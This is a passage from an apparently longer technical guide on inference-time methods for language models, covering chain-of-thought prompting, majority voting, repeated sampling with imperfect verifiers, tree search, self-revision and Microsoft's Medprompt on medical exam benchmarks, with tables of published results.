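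It is also unclear how much of the gain on grade-school problems comes from serial depth. The theorems apply only from some unspecified length onwards, and a model with dozens of layers may well be able to solve a four-operation problem in one pass. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) offer some evidence that long reasoning is often unnecessary. They took internal states from a model's chain of thought and sorted them by whether inserting them into the direct prompt gave the right answer. From the two groups they computed a direction for each question, then rotated one internal state of the direct prompt towards it before the model wrote anything. Over 25 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46% with direct answers, 69% with a chain of thought and 85% with the rotation, which used a tenth as many tokens as the chain of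 thought. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 52%, 77% and 86%.

This can't replace a prompt, because sorting the states requires knowing the right answer, and the direction may contain some of that answer. Still, the result suggests that a chain of thought helps in two ways. On long problems it provides sequential computation that the network otherwise lacks, and on short ones it may mostly steer the network towards something it could have done in fewer tokens.

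### Where steps help and where they don't

After 2022 people began adding "think step by step" to prompts of every kind. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, checked whether this was justified. They first collected 1,218 comparisons of results with and without written steps, from 110 papers presented at three conferences in 2024. Written steps raised average scores by 14.2 points in symbolic reasoning, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories combined, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

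They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves, without examples in the prompt. The averages, in percent correct, follow the same pattern:

| Type of task | Direct answer | With written steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (such as reading comprehension) | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
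| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

For the last three types, Sprague and colleagues tested each of the 182 pairings of model and dataset separately, using a strict significance threshold to account for the number of tests. The gain was significant in 59 pairings. Nearly half of those were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two collections of exam questions from many subjects, including mathematics and physics.

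About a tenth of the exam questions in MMLU had an equals sign in either the question or the model's response. For Llama 3.1 70B, those questions accounted for 94% of the gain from written steps. This often-cited figure is near the top of a wide range, with the share at 58% for GPT-4o and only 10% for Llama 2 7B. It is also a share of a small gain, since Llama 3.1 70B improved by just 1.9 points in total. The pattern is more consistent on MMLU Pro, where the gains are mostly larger and the share was about 80% or more for 13 of the 14 models. The equals sign is a good description of where steps help, but a poor rule for deciding in advance whether to ask for them, since it may appear only in the response.

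These comparisons favour chain-of-thought prompting in that it uses many more tokens than answering directly, and Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give both methods the same token budget. With the same budget, a model could answer directly from several prompts and take a vote. Voting can also improve chain-of-thought results, as the next section describes.

### Letting a program do the arithmetic

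Solving a word problem requires translating the text into a calculation and then carrying the calculation out. In program-aided prompting, the model translates the problem into a short program, and a Python interpreter runs it. As in the lamp example, this removes arithmetic errors but not translation errors.

To measure the two kinds of work separately, Sprague and colleagues had models write the program first and then varied who carried it out. They used GSM8K and GSM8K-Hard, a version with the same problems but much larger numbers. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

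| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 39.1 | 12.8 |
| Model writes steps in words | 96.1 | 47.8 |
| Model writes a program, then answers directly | 42.2 | 15.8 |
| Model writes a program, then works through it in steps | 94.7 | 49.7 |
| Model writes a program, Python runs it | 94.4 | 68.0 |

The model's direct answers scored only 3 points higher when its context included a written program, so nearly all of the benefit of written steps came from carrying out the calculation. Python did this much better than the model when the numbers were large. On GSM8K-Hard, using the interpreter scored 18 to 26 points higher than chain of thought for the four models tested.

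On the original GSM8K, however, chain of thought scored slightly higher for three of the four models. A good model can handle the small numbers there, so an interpreter has few arithmetic errors to correct, and writing a program introduces other errors. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues recalculated every equation in PaLM's reasoning with a calculator in 2022, its score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%. The drop in accuracy with the interpreter, from 94.4% to 68.0%, is harder to explain, since Python has no trouble with large numbers. Implausible quantities may have misled the model, or some of the answers in the modified benchmark may be wrong.

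Logic puzzles show the same division of labour. On one set of deductive problems, Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.5% with a chain of thought. When it instead translated each problem into formulas for Z3, an automated theorem prover, it scored 91.7%, even though about a tenth of its formulas didn't run and were counted as guesses. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such solvers. Its universality matters because many multi-step questions have no agreed translation into code or logic.

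### Problems longer than the examples

Wei and colleagues tested whether examples with written steps teach a model a general procedure that it can apply to longer problems. They asked for the last letters of several words, joined together (for "Lady Gaga", the answer is "ya"). The examples all had two words. PaLM 540B got about 99% right with two words, 94.8% with three and 63.0% with four.

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) looked for the same effect in planning, using Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Examples with written steps helped when they closely matched the type of problem, but the benefit faded quickly once the stacks were taller than those in the examples. The models had apparently learned a pattern that fitted the examples and little of the general method, which works for stacks of any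 height.

The small networks that Feng and colleagues trained did better, but on an easier test. After training on expressions with up to 15 operations, a three-layer network still performed well on expressions with 16 to 18. Even a model that has learned the right procedure can fail on a long problem, because a small chance of error at each step adds up (the Towers of Hanoi case covers how quickly).

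### How training absorbed the method

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered PaLM 8B's score on GSM8K, from 4.9% to 4.1%. Two years later, in tests by Sprague and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.5% when it answered directly and 85.4% when it wrote out its steps. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the size a model needs to benefit from chain of thought keeps falling, partly because developers now fine-tune models for it.

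Developers train models to write out their reasoning in two main ways. One is to fine-tune a model on many worked solutions, so that it learns to answer mathematical questions in steps. The other is reinforcement learning, the main method for producing reasoning models. It rewards correct final answers, so if longer chains with some checking and backtracking lead to correct answers more often, the model learns to write more of them.

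A model that already writes steps gains little from a request to do so. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, retested the two methods of 2022 on GSM8K with three models from 2024. The last column gives the best score with any number of examples from the benchmark's training set:

| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | With examples showing steps |
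|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |

Mathstral, which was trained specifically for mathematics, lost almost 10 points when it had to follow other people's worked examples. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to distraction, since the model has to imitate the examples' style and format while solving the problem. The sentence still added 14 points for Llama, which has no special training in mathematics, but only about 2 for the others. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so a gain of 2 is close to what chance could produce.

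The measured gain for Llama also depends heavily on the baseline. In the tests by Sprague and colleagues, Llama scored 18.5% when prompted to answer immediately. It scored 67.3% when given only the question, because it wrote out steps for many problems without being asked. Llama therefore achieved roughly three quarters of the apparent gain from chain-of-thought prompting without such a prompt, although the two setups also differ in other ways. When a paper compares a new method with direct answers, most of the gain may come from steps that the model would have written anyway.

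Answer format can distort the comparison further. Pushkin and colleagues scored the same Qwen2.5 solutions in two ways. With one example in the prompt, the model scored 3.0% when a simple program looked for the answer in the benchmark's own notation, and 86.9% when they asked the model in a second request to restate its answer as a number. Under the first method, scores rose steadily as they added examples, which could easily be mistaken for better reasoning.

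The second of the Wharton School's Prompting Science Reports, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), extended the comparison to reasoning models. Meincke and colleagues again used GPQA Diamond and asked every question many times, with and without a request to think step by step. The request raised the average accuracy of non-reasoning models somewhat, but it made their answers more variable and made them miss some questions they otherwise got right. Reasoning models became little or no more accurate and took 20 to 80% longer to answer.

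Both retests used models that are now well behind the best, but the trend gives no reason to expect the sentence to help more on newer ones. Many reasoning models instead have an effort setting, which controls roughly how much the model writes before it answers. A higher setting takes longer and costs more money, and it is most worthwhile on the kinds of problems where written steps helped.

The order of the output still matters for models that do not reason before they reply. Pushkin and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B was asked how much water was in a mixture of two fruit drinks. It first answered "16 liters", then correctly calculated 6 + 9 = 15, but returned to 16 after several more lines of confused arithmetic. A form or program that requires the answer before the explanation can cause the same problem, and the two fields are easy to swap.

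## Sampling many answers and choosing among them

Two runs of the same prompt can produce different chains of thought, and a mistake in one may not occur in the other. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this variation to raise scores without changing the prompt. Their method, self-consistency, samples several solutions at a temperature above zero and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

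In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. When PaLM 540B took the most likely token at every step, it subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. One calculated 60 − 20 − 15, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Correct solutions all give the same number, but wrong answers tend to differ because a solution can go wrong in many ways.

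With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. The weaker UL2 20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, and PaLM gained less than 2 points on CommonsenseQA. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten samples.

Voting alone doesn't explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues also put the prompt's examples in 40 different orders and took a vote over the model's most likely answer to each version. This raised LaMDA 137B's accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 sampled solutions to a single prompt raised it to 27.7%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the solution made almost no difference, so those probabilities contained little information about which solutions were right. The share of samples that agreed was more informative, because the model was less accurate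 on questions where fewer samples agreed.

### When more votes make the answer worse

As the number of samples grows, a vote among them settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A vote over enough samples is almost always right. But if the model gives the right answer 35% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, and the rest are spread over other answers, voting makes accuracy worse. A single sample is right 35% of the time, a vote over 40 samples about 24%, and a vote over 400 about 1%.

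Over a whole benchmark, voting therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this the modal ceiling and estimate that a vote has settled within a few dozen samples. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct essays will rarely be identical. (Voting on each step of a long task belongs to the Towers of Hanoi case.)

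### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

If a reliable test can recognise a right answer, that answer only has to appear once among the samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how often at least one sample is right on five tasks: two sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), formal proofs, programming contests, and SWE-bench Lite, which involves repairing real software. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, or 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long exchange between the model and its harness.

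Their measure was coverage, or pass@k. Drawing exactly k samples and checking whether any is right would give a noisy estimate. Instead they drew a larger number n, counted the c right ones, and calculated how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only wrong answers. If 2 of 10 samples are right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 49% here and underestimates pass@k on average.

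| Model | Task | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma 2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia 160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43%. For many models, coverage (the share of problems that at least one sample solves) rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in samples. Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with c ≈ exp(ak^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are constants. The fit was poor for some models on formal proofs. More samples do not always help. No Pythia model solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

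Coverage grows slowly with more samples because problems differ in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama 3 8B Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that success rate, ten samples would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding Gemma 7B as a second model helps less than one might hope, since both models mostly struggle with the same problems.

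Repeated sampling can also save money. In the same harness, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. With 300 issues, the difference in score could be due to chance, but the Claude run cost nearly five times as much. However, the DeepSeek result relies on using the benchmark's own tests both to pick the successful attempt and to score it. A developer whose tests do not cover the bug would benefit less from the extra attempts.

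The two sets of word problems have no such tests, so Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority vote, by a reward model (a network trained to score answers), and by a vote weighted with those scores. Llama 3 8B Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4% between 100 and 10,000 samples, but the largest improvement from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%, about one problem in 128.

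High coverage would mean little if the model were guessing numbers by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's chains of thought that had reached correct answers on GSM8K, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, even on problems that the model rarely solved. A good verifier would therefore have had valid reasoning to recognise. The check did not cover the very small Pythia model on MATH, where luck may account for more of the 57%.

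Newer models show the same gap between producing a correct answer and choosing it. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), on a hard set of problems, going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of answers selected with a trained verifier stayed at about 38%. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested models on finding the right point to click on a screen. A perfect choice among eight samples would have added 5 to 11 points to accuracy, but choosing the most central of the eight changed it by between −1.4 and +0.3 points.

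### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose a sample is right with probability p, and a verifier passes every right answer but also passes a wrong one with probability f. If p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, then out of 1,000 samples 100 are right and pass, while 900 are wrong and 45 of those pass. Of the 145 accepted answers, 100 are right, or 69%. In general:

P(right | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

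This formula does not depend on the number of samples. Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. The table applies Iyengar's formula for N samples to the same example. That formula multiplies this ceiling by the chance that at least one sample passes, 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the share of samples that pass (here 14.5%).

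| Samples | At least one is right | The system returns a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 69% |

For the ceiling to reach 95%, the verifier could pass only about one in 170 wrong answers. Harder problems need a stricter verifier, because fewer of the samples are right. At p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, the ceiling is 17%. If the verifier never passes a wrong answer, more sampling makes up for the right answers it rejects. Otherwise, rejecting right answers also lowers the ceiling. If the verifier in the first example also rejected half of the right answers, the ceiling would fall from 69% to 53%.

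In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in code. Their verifier was the original unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used much more thorough hidden tests to decide which programs were right. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also turned each number into an integer, and it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

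Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. Some of these models were so unreliable that even with unlimited sampling they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Tasks with poor tests caused most of this problem, so better tests would raise the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when wrong programs do damage. They gave each right program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computation was free, and with a high enough penalty the best number is zero. Later attempts are less worthwhile because models solve the easy tasks in the first few, which leaves mostly hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

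Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote of judges can even lower the ceiling on accuracy. For example, if voting raises the acceptance rate of right answers from 80% to 90% and that of wrong answers from 20% to 25%, the ceiling falls because the rate for wrong answers rises by a larger factor. Iyengar observed a lower ceiling with voting on MATH-500 but not on the science questions of GPQA.

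### Searching through partial solutions

Independent samples can waste many tokens on solutions that failed at the first step. Tree search checks partial solutions and continues only the promising ones. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested it with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

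The search has three steps, each an equation that combines two of the remaining numbers. GPT-4 first proposes several equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. A second prompt asks it whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24, and it rates them "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The software collects three ratings for each candidate, keeps the best five candidates, and repeats the process. These are the results on 100 fairly hard games:

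| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | 4% |
| Vote over 100 chains of thought | 9% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

About 60% of the chains of thought had failed after the first equation. The comparison with the best of 100 chains is reasonably fair, since a program can check whether an expression equals 24 and the two methods generated similar amounts of text. Tree search generated about 5,500 tokens per game and cost $0.74, while the 100 chains used 6,700 tokens and cost $0.47. A gap of 25 points on 100 games is too large to be due to chance.

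The Game of 24 suits the method unusually well because it has short steps and early dead ends that a model can recognise. An ordinary program can also solve the game by trying every combination, so the result matters mainly as evidence about search. On 100 questions from GSM8K, a simpler tree search scored 90% and a single chain of thought scored 86%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Judging partial solutions is often harder than checking finished ones. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a verifier for complete outputs may not help choose between intermediate steps. In small crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rated a correctly filled grid as impossible because it didn't recognise a rare word, and the software then abandoned that branch. Tree search with this pruning solved 4 of 20 crosswords. Without pruning, it found full solutions to 4, including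 3 that the pruned search had missed, but it returned only one of them as its final answer.

For the Game of 24, though, proposing good steps mattered more than judging them. The search solved 64% of games when GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 judged them, but only 31% when the models swapped roles.

### Asking a model to revise its answer

Revision works on one answer at a time. The model answers, receives or writes criticism, and tries again with that criticism in the prompt. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a short note on what went wrong. The software adds the note to the next prompt, keeping at most the last three notes. For programming tasks, the model also writes up to six tests, and their results determine whether it tries again.

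In Reflexion, a model writes tests for its own program and revises the program when it fails them. This raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0% but lowered it on MBPP from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests. Of the programs that passed them, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, where the loop often stopped at a wrong program. Repeated sampling is limited in the same way when the tests used to choose an answer accept wrong programs.

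They also removed parts of the method on 50 hard Rust programming tasks. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 68% with tests and written notes, 60% with tests but no notes, and 52% with notes but no tests. Each 8-point difference is only four tasks, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that revising without tests can make answers worse.

An agent that used notes completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks within 12 trials, far more than an agent that retried without notes. The environment was reset before each trial, which is rarely possible once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

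Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined revision with no outside feedback at all. They asked a model to answer, review its answer, and answer again. Accuracy in percent changed as follows:

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
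| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The small decline for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K could be due to chance, but the larger declines were too big for that. The models could not reliably tell whether their answers were right, and they often abandoned a correct answer when asked to look for problems. The wording also mattered. With a more neutral request, Llama 2's score fell only to 58.0% after the first revision.

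Earlier studies had reported large gains because their software used the answer key to decide when to stop. When Huang and colleagues reproduced this setup, GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question has five options, and a model told that its choice was wrong can pick another. Two rounds of random guessing among the remaining options would raise the score to about 88%, so nearly all of the gain could come from the answer key.

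Another reported gain came from a poor first prompt. The task was to write text that included a list of given concepts, and only the request for feedback had made the requirement clear. When Huang and colleagues moved that instruction into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% immediately and 75.1% after revision. (They also compared debate between copies of a model with voting, which the case on teams of agents takes up.)

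These results are about reasoning, and revision can work better on other tasks. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 revise short passages of creative writing, the passages' coherence score rose from 6.2 to 7.7 out of 10, although the scores also came from GPT-4.

### Reasoning models

Huang and colleagues tested models that had little training in checking their own work. Reasoning models learn some checking and backtracking as a by-product of reinforcement learning, but developers can also train the skill directly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that after this training, even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately and corrected more errors during reasoning. The limits that Huang and colleagues found were therefore partly due to how developers trained models in 2023.

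The reasoning models of 2025 still had some weakness in checking their own answers. *RiddleBench* (2025) gave QwQ 32B flawed solutions to puzzles and asked whether the reasoning was sound. The model flagged 44.1% of the flawed solutions that another model had written, but only 17.3% of its own. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the model's own mistakes came from puzzles it had already failed to solve. QwQ is also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models. They still suggest that it is better to have a different model check the answers, and better still to use a test.

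Parallel sampling can improve results even when the model already reasons at length. *OMIBench* (2026) used olympiad-level problems with several images and allowed up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning per sample. With majority voting over 1 to 16 samples, scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of samples doubled. At that rate, each further gain of the same size takes twice as many additional samples as the last.

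Reinforcement learning may also reduce the benefit of extra samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that this training can raise the score for a single attempt while lowering coverage at 256 attempts, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. The average single-attempt score rises from 26% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could solve only the first.

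The best way to spend a budget therefore varies with the model, the task and the verifier. Iyengar recommends a pilot on tasks with known answers, typically 8 to 64 samples per task, to estimate how often the model is right and how often the verifier is wrong. In tests on seven benchmarks, plans based on these pilots came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always adding judges, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

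## Medprompt, a stack of prompting methods for medical exams

MedQA is a benchmark of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, with a test set of 1,273 four-option questions. In 2023 Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine, held the best score, 86.5%, and many researchers assumed that a general model could not match it without similar training. Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft tested this assumption in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). Their procedure, Medprompt, combined worked examples, chains of thought and voting, and raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its weights.

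### How Medprompt answers a question

Medprompt needs a set of practice questions with known answers. In one of them, a 22-year-old marathon runner has pain in his right ribs on long runs, and ribs 4 and 5 don't move properly when he breathes out. The task is to pick the muscle that would be most useful in correcting this, and the options are the anterior scalene, latissimus dorsi, pectoralis minor and quadratus lumborum.

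Before any testing, an embedding model converts each practice question into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. GPT-4 then writes a chain of thought and chooses an answer. For the question about the runner, it wrote that the main muscle involved was not among the options, but that the pectoralis minor could help because it attaches to the third to fifth ribs and can pull them down. That answer matches the key, so the software stores the question with its vector, reasoning and answer. It discards any question that GPT-4 gets wrong. The filter is imperfect because a pure guess among four options would pass a quarter of the time, even if the reasoning was faulty.

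Now suppose a test question concerns a rower with a similar rib problem. The software computes its vector v and compares it with the vector u of every stored question:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The five closest questions, probably including the runner's, go into the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning for each, followed by the rower's question. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a new order each time, and the software returns the option GPT-4 chose most often. Shuffling helps because language models tend to favour options in certain positions. If the order never changed, a preference for the first option would add votes for the same answer in every run.

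### Comparison with specialist models

Nori and colleagues compared Medprompt with Med-PaLM 2 on nine sets of questions. These are six of the results, in percent correct:

| Questions | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with five examples | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.5 | 81.4 | 90.2 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 72.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 81.8 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
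| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 88.7 | 86.4 | 95.8 |
| MMLU, college medicine | 83.2 | 76.9 | 89.0 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 95.2 | 93.8 | 95.2 |

On MedQA, GPT-4 with Medprompt made 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It used five calls per question, while many of Med-PaLM 2's answers took 44. It led by only one question out of 500 on PubMedQA, and the two tied on professional medicine.

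The table probably overstates what Medprompt added to GPT-4. The scores with five examples come from an earlier study of GPT-4's original release. Medprompt used GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, according to the follow-up paper, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), so some of the improvement may come from the newer model.

The comparison with Med-PaLM 2 has a bigger problem, since the two systems were built on different base models. It shows that a strong general model with good prompts could beat a specialist, but it doesn't measure what medical training adds to a given model. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) measured this in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They took ten language models that had been further trained on medical text and compared each with its original general model, choosing the best prompt for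 each model separately. On questions about clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. When they fine-tuned both models in each pair on the benchmark's training questions, the medical models did better on exam-style questions by only 1.6% on average.

Jeong and colleagues also found that using the same prompt for every model and skipping significance tests made medical training look more useful than it was. They tested public models with 7 to 70 billion weights, so medical fine-tuning might still have helped GPT-4.

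### What each component added

An ablation measures the contribution of each part of a system by adding or removing parts one at a time. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* gives the MedQA score after each addition:

| Prompt | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.7% | |
| Plus five random examples | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| Plus GPT-4's own reasoning in the examples | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Similar examples instead of random ones | 88.4% | +1.1 |
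| Plus a vote over five shuffled runs | 90.2% | +1.8 |

Choosing examples by similarity was the most elaborate component and added the least, 1.1 points. That amounts to 14 questions, and since each score has a standard error of about 1 point, the gain could be due to chance. Each component's measured gain also depends on the order in which the components were added. Reasoning might have added less if voting had come first, so Nori and colleagues treat the figures as approximations. Using 20 examples and 11 runs raised the final score only to 90.6%.

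With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples contained its own reasoning and 83.8% when they contained the reasoning clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2's prompts. GPT-4's explanations were longer and went in smaller steps, which may have suited it better. Anyone building such a prompt can therefore leave out the clinicians' explanations, the most expensive part, but the practice questions still need an answer key.

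The researchers set aside a random 20% of each benchmark and didn't look at it until the design was final, so that they could check whether Medprompt worked on questions that hadn't been used to design it. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on these hidden questions and 90.6% on the rest, so there is no sign that they had tuned it to the questions they could see. This comparison doesn't show whether the questions were in GPT-4's training data. An earlier test for memorisation found no evidence that they were, but such a test cannot rule it out.

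Nothing in the procedure is specific to medicine. On two sets of nursing questions and six other subjects, including law, accounting and electrical engineering, Medprompt scored an average of 7.3 points higher than a prompt with the question alone, compared with a gain of 7.1 points on the medical benchmarks. A modified version later reached 90.10% on the full MMLU benchmark of 57 subjects, according to McKay in *Microsoft Shares New Prompting Techniques*.

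### The same components on o1-preview

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model. The Medprompt team tested the components on it separately. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* reports the scores with a plain prompt and the change in points from each addition:

| Prompt | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU (medical) | Japanese licensing exam |
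|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 94.9% | 81.4% | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| Five random examples | −1.4 | 0.0 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| Five similar examples | −2.2 | +1.2 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Detailed description of the task | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Vote over 5 runs | +0.7 | +1.3 | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| Vote over 15 runs | +1.1 | +2.0 | +0.6 | +1.5 |

With a plain prompt, o1-preview scored 4.7 points higher on MedQA than GPT-4 with Medprompt. The sequel's results table lists 96.0% for a prompt without examples, but that figure matches the vote over 15 runs. The Japanese exam took place after the model's training cutoff, so o1-preview cannot have memorised its questions. The exam has only 275 questions, though, so each change in that column amounts to about two to four questions.

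With o1-preview, examples no longer helped on average, and they lowered scores on MedQA, where similar examples hurt more than random ones. Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model. The published template shows examples with answers but no reasoning, so this was not an exact test of Medprompt's examples, which include reasoning. Asking for a chain of thought was also unnecessary because o1-preview writes one anyway, and OpenAI advised against asking. Only voting still helped on every benchmark, and 15 runs added just 1 or 2 points.

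GPT-4o with a few examples in the prompt scored about 88% on the 1,273 MedQA questions, for a total cost of about $5. Medprompt on GPT-4o scored about 92% for $50, and a vote over five runs of o1-preview scored about 96% for $500. Each step added about 51 correct answers, at roughly 90 cents per added answer in the first step and $9 in the second. A single run of o1-preview cost around $100, about half as much as Medprompt on the older GPT-4 Turbo. Anyone still paying for that setup could get better answers for less by switching to o1-preview without Medprompt. Medprompt on GPT-4o remained worthwhile for people on a smaller budget.

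### Harder questions and newer studies

Scores in the mid-nineties leave little room for improvement, and some MedQA questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys. In *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 862 questions that fewer than half of their test models had answered correctly. With GPT-4o, Medprompt scored 24.3% and an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt scored 26.2%. With the reasoning model o3-mini, the scores were 33.6% and 33.0%, a difference within the variation between runs. Medprompt was also slightly worse than the ordinary prompt on GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini.

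The choice of questions may explain part of this, since voting can't help when a model's most common answer is wrong. Plain majority voting didn't raise the score of any of the four models either. Medprompt's gains on MedQA may therefore have come largely from questions that GPT-4 already answered correctly some of the time.

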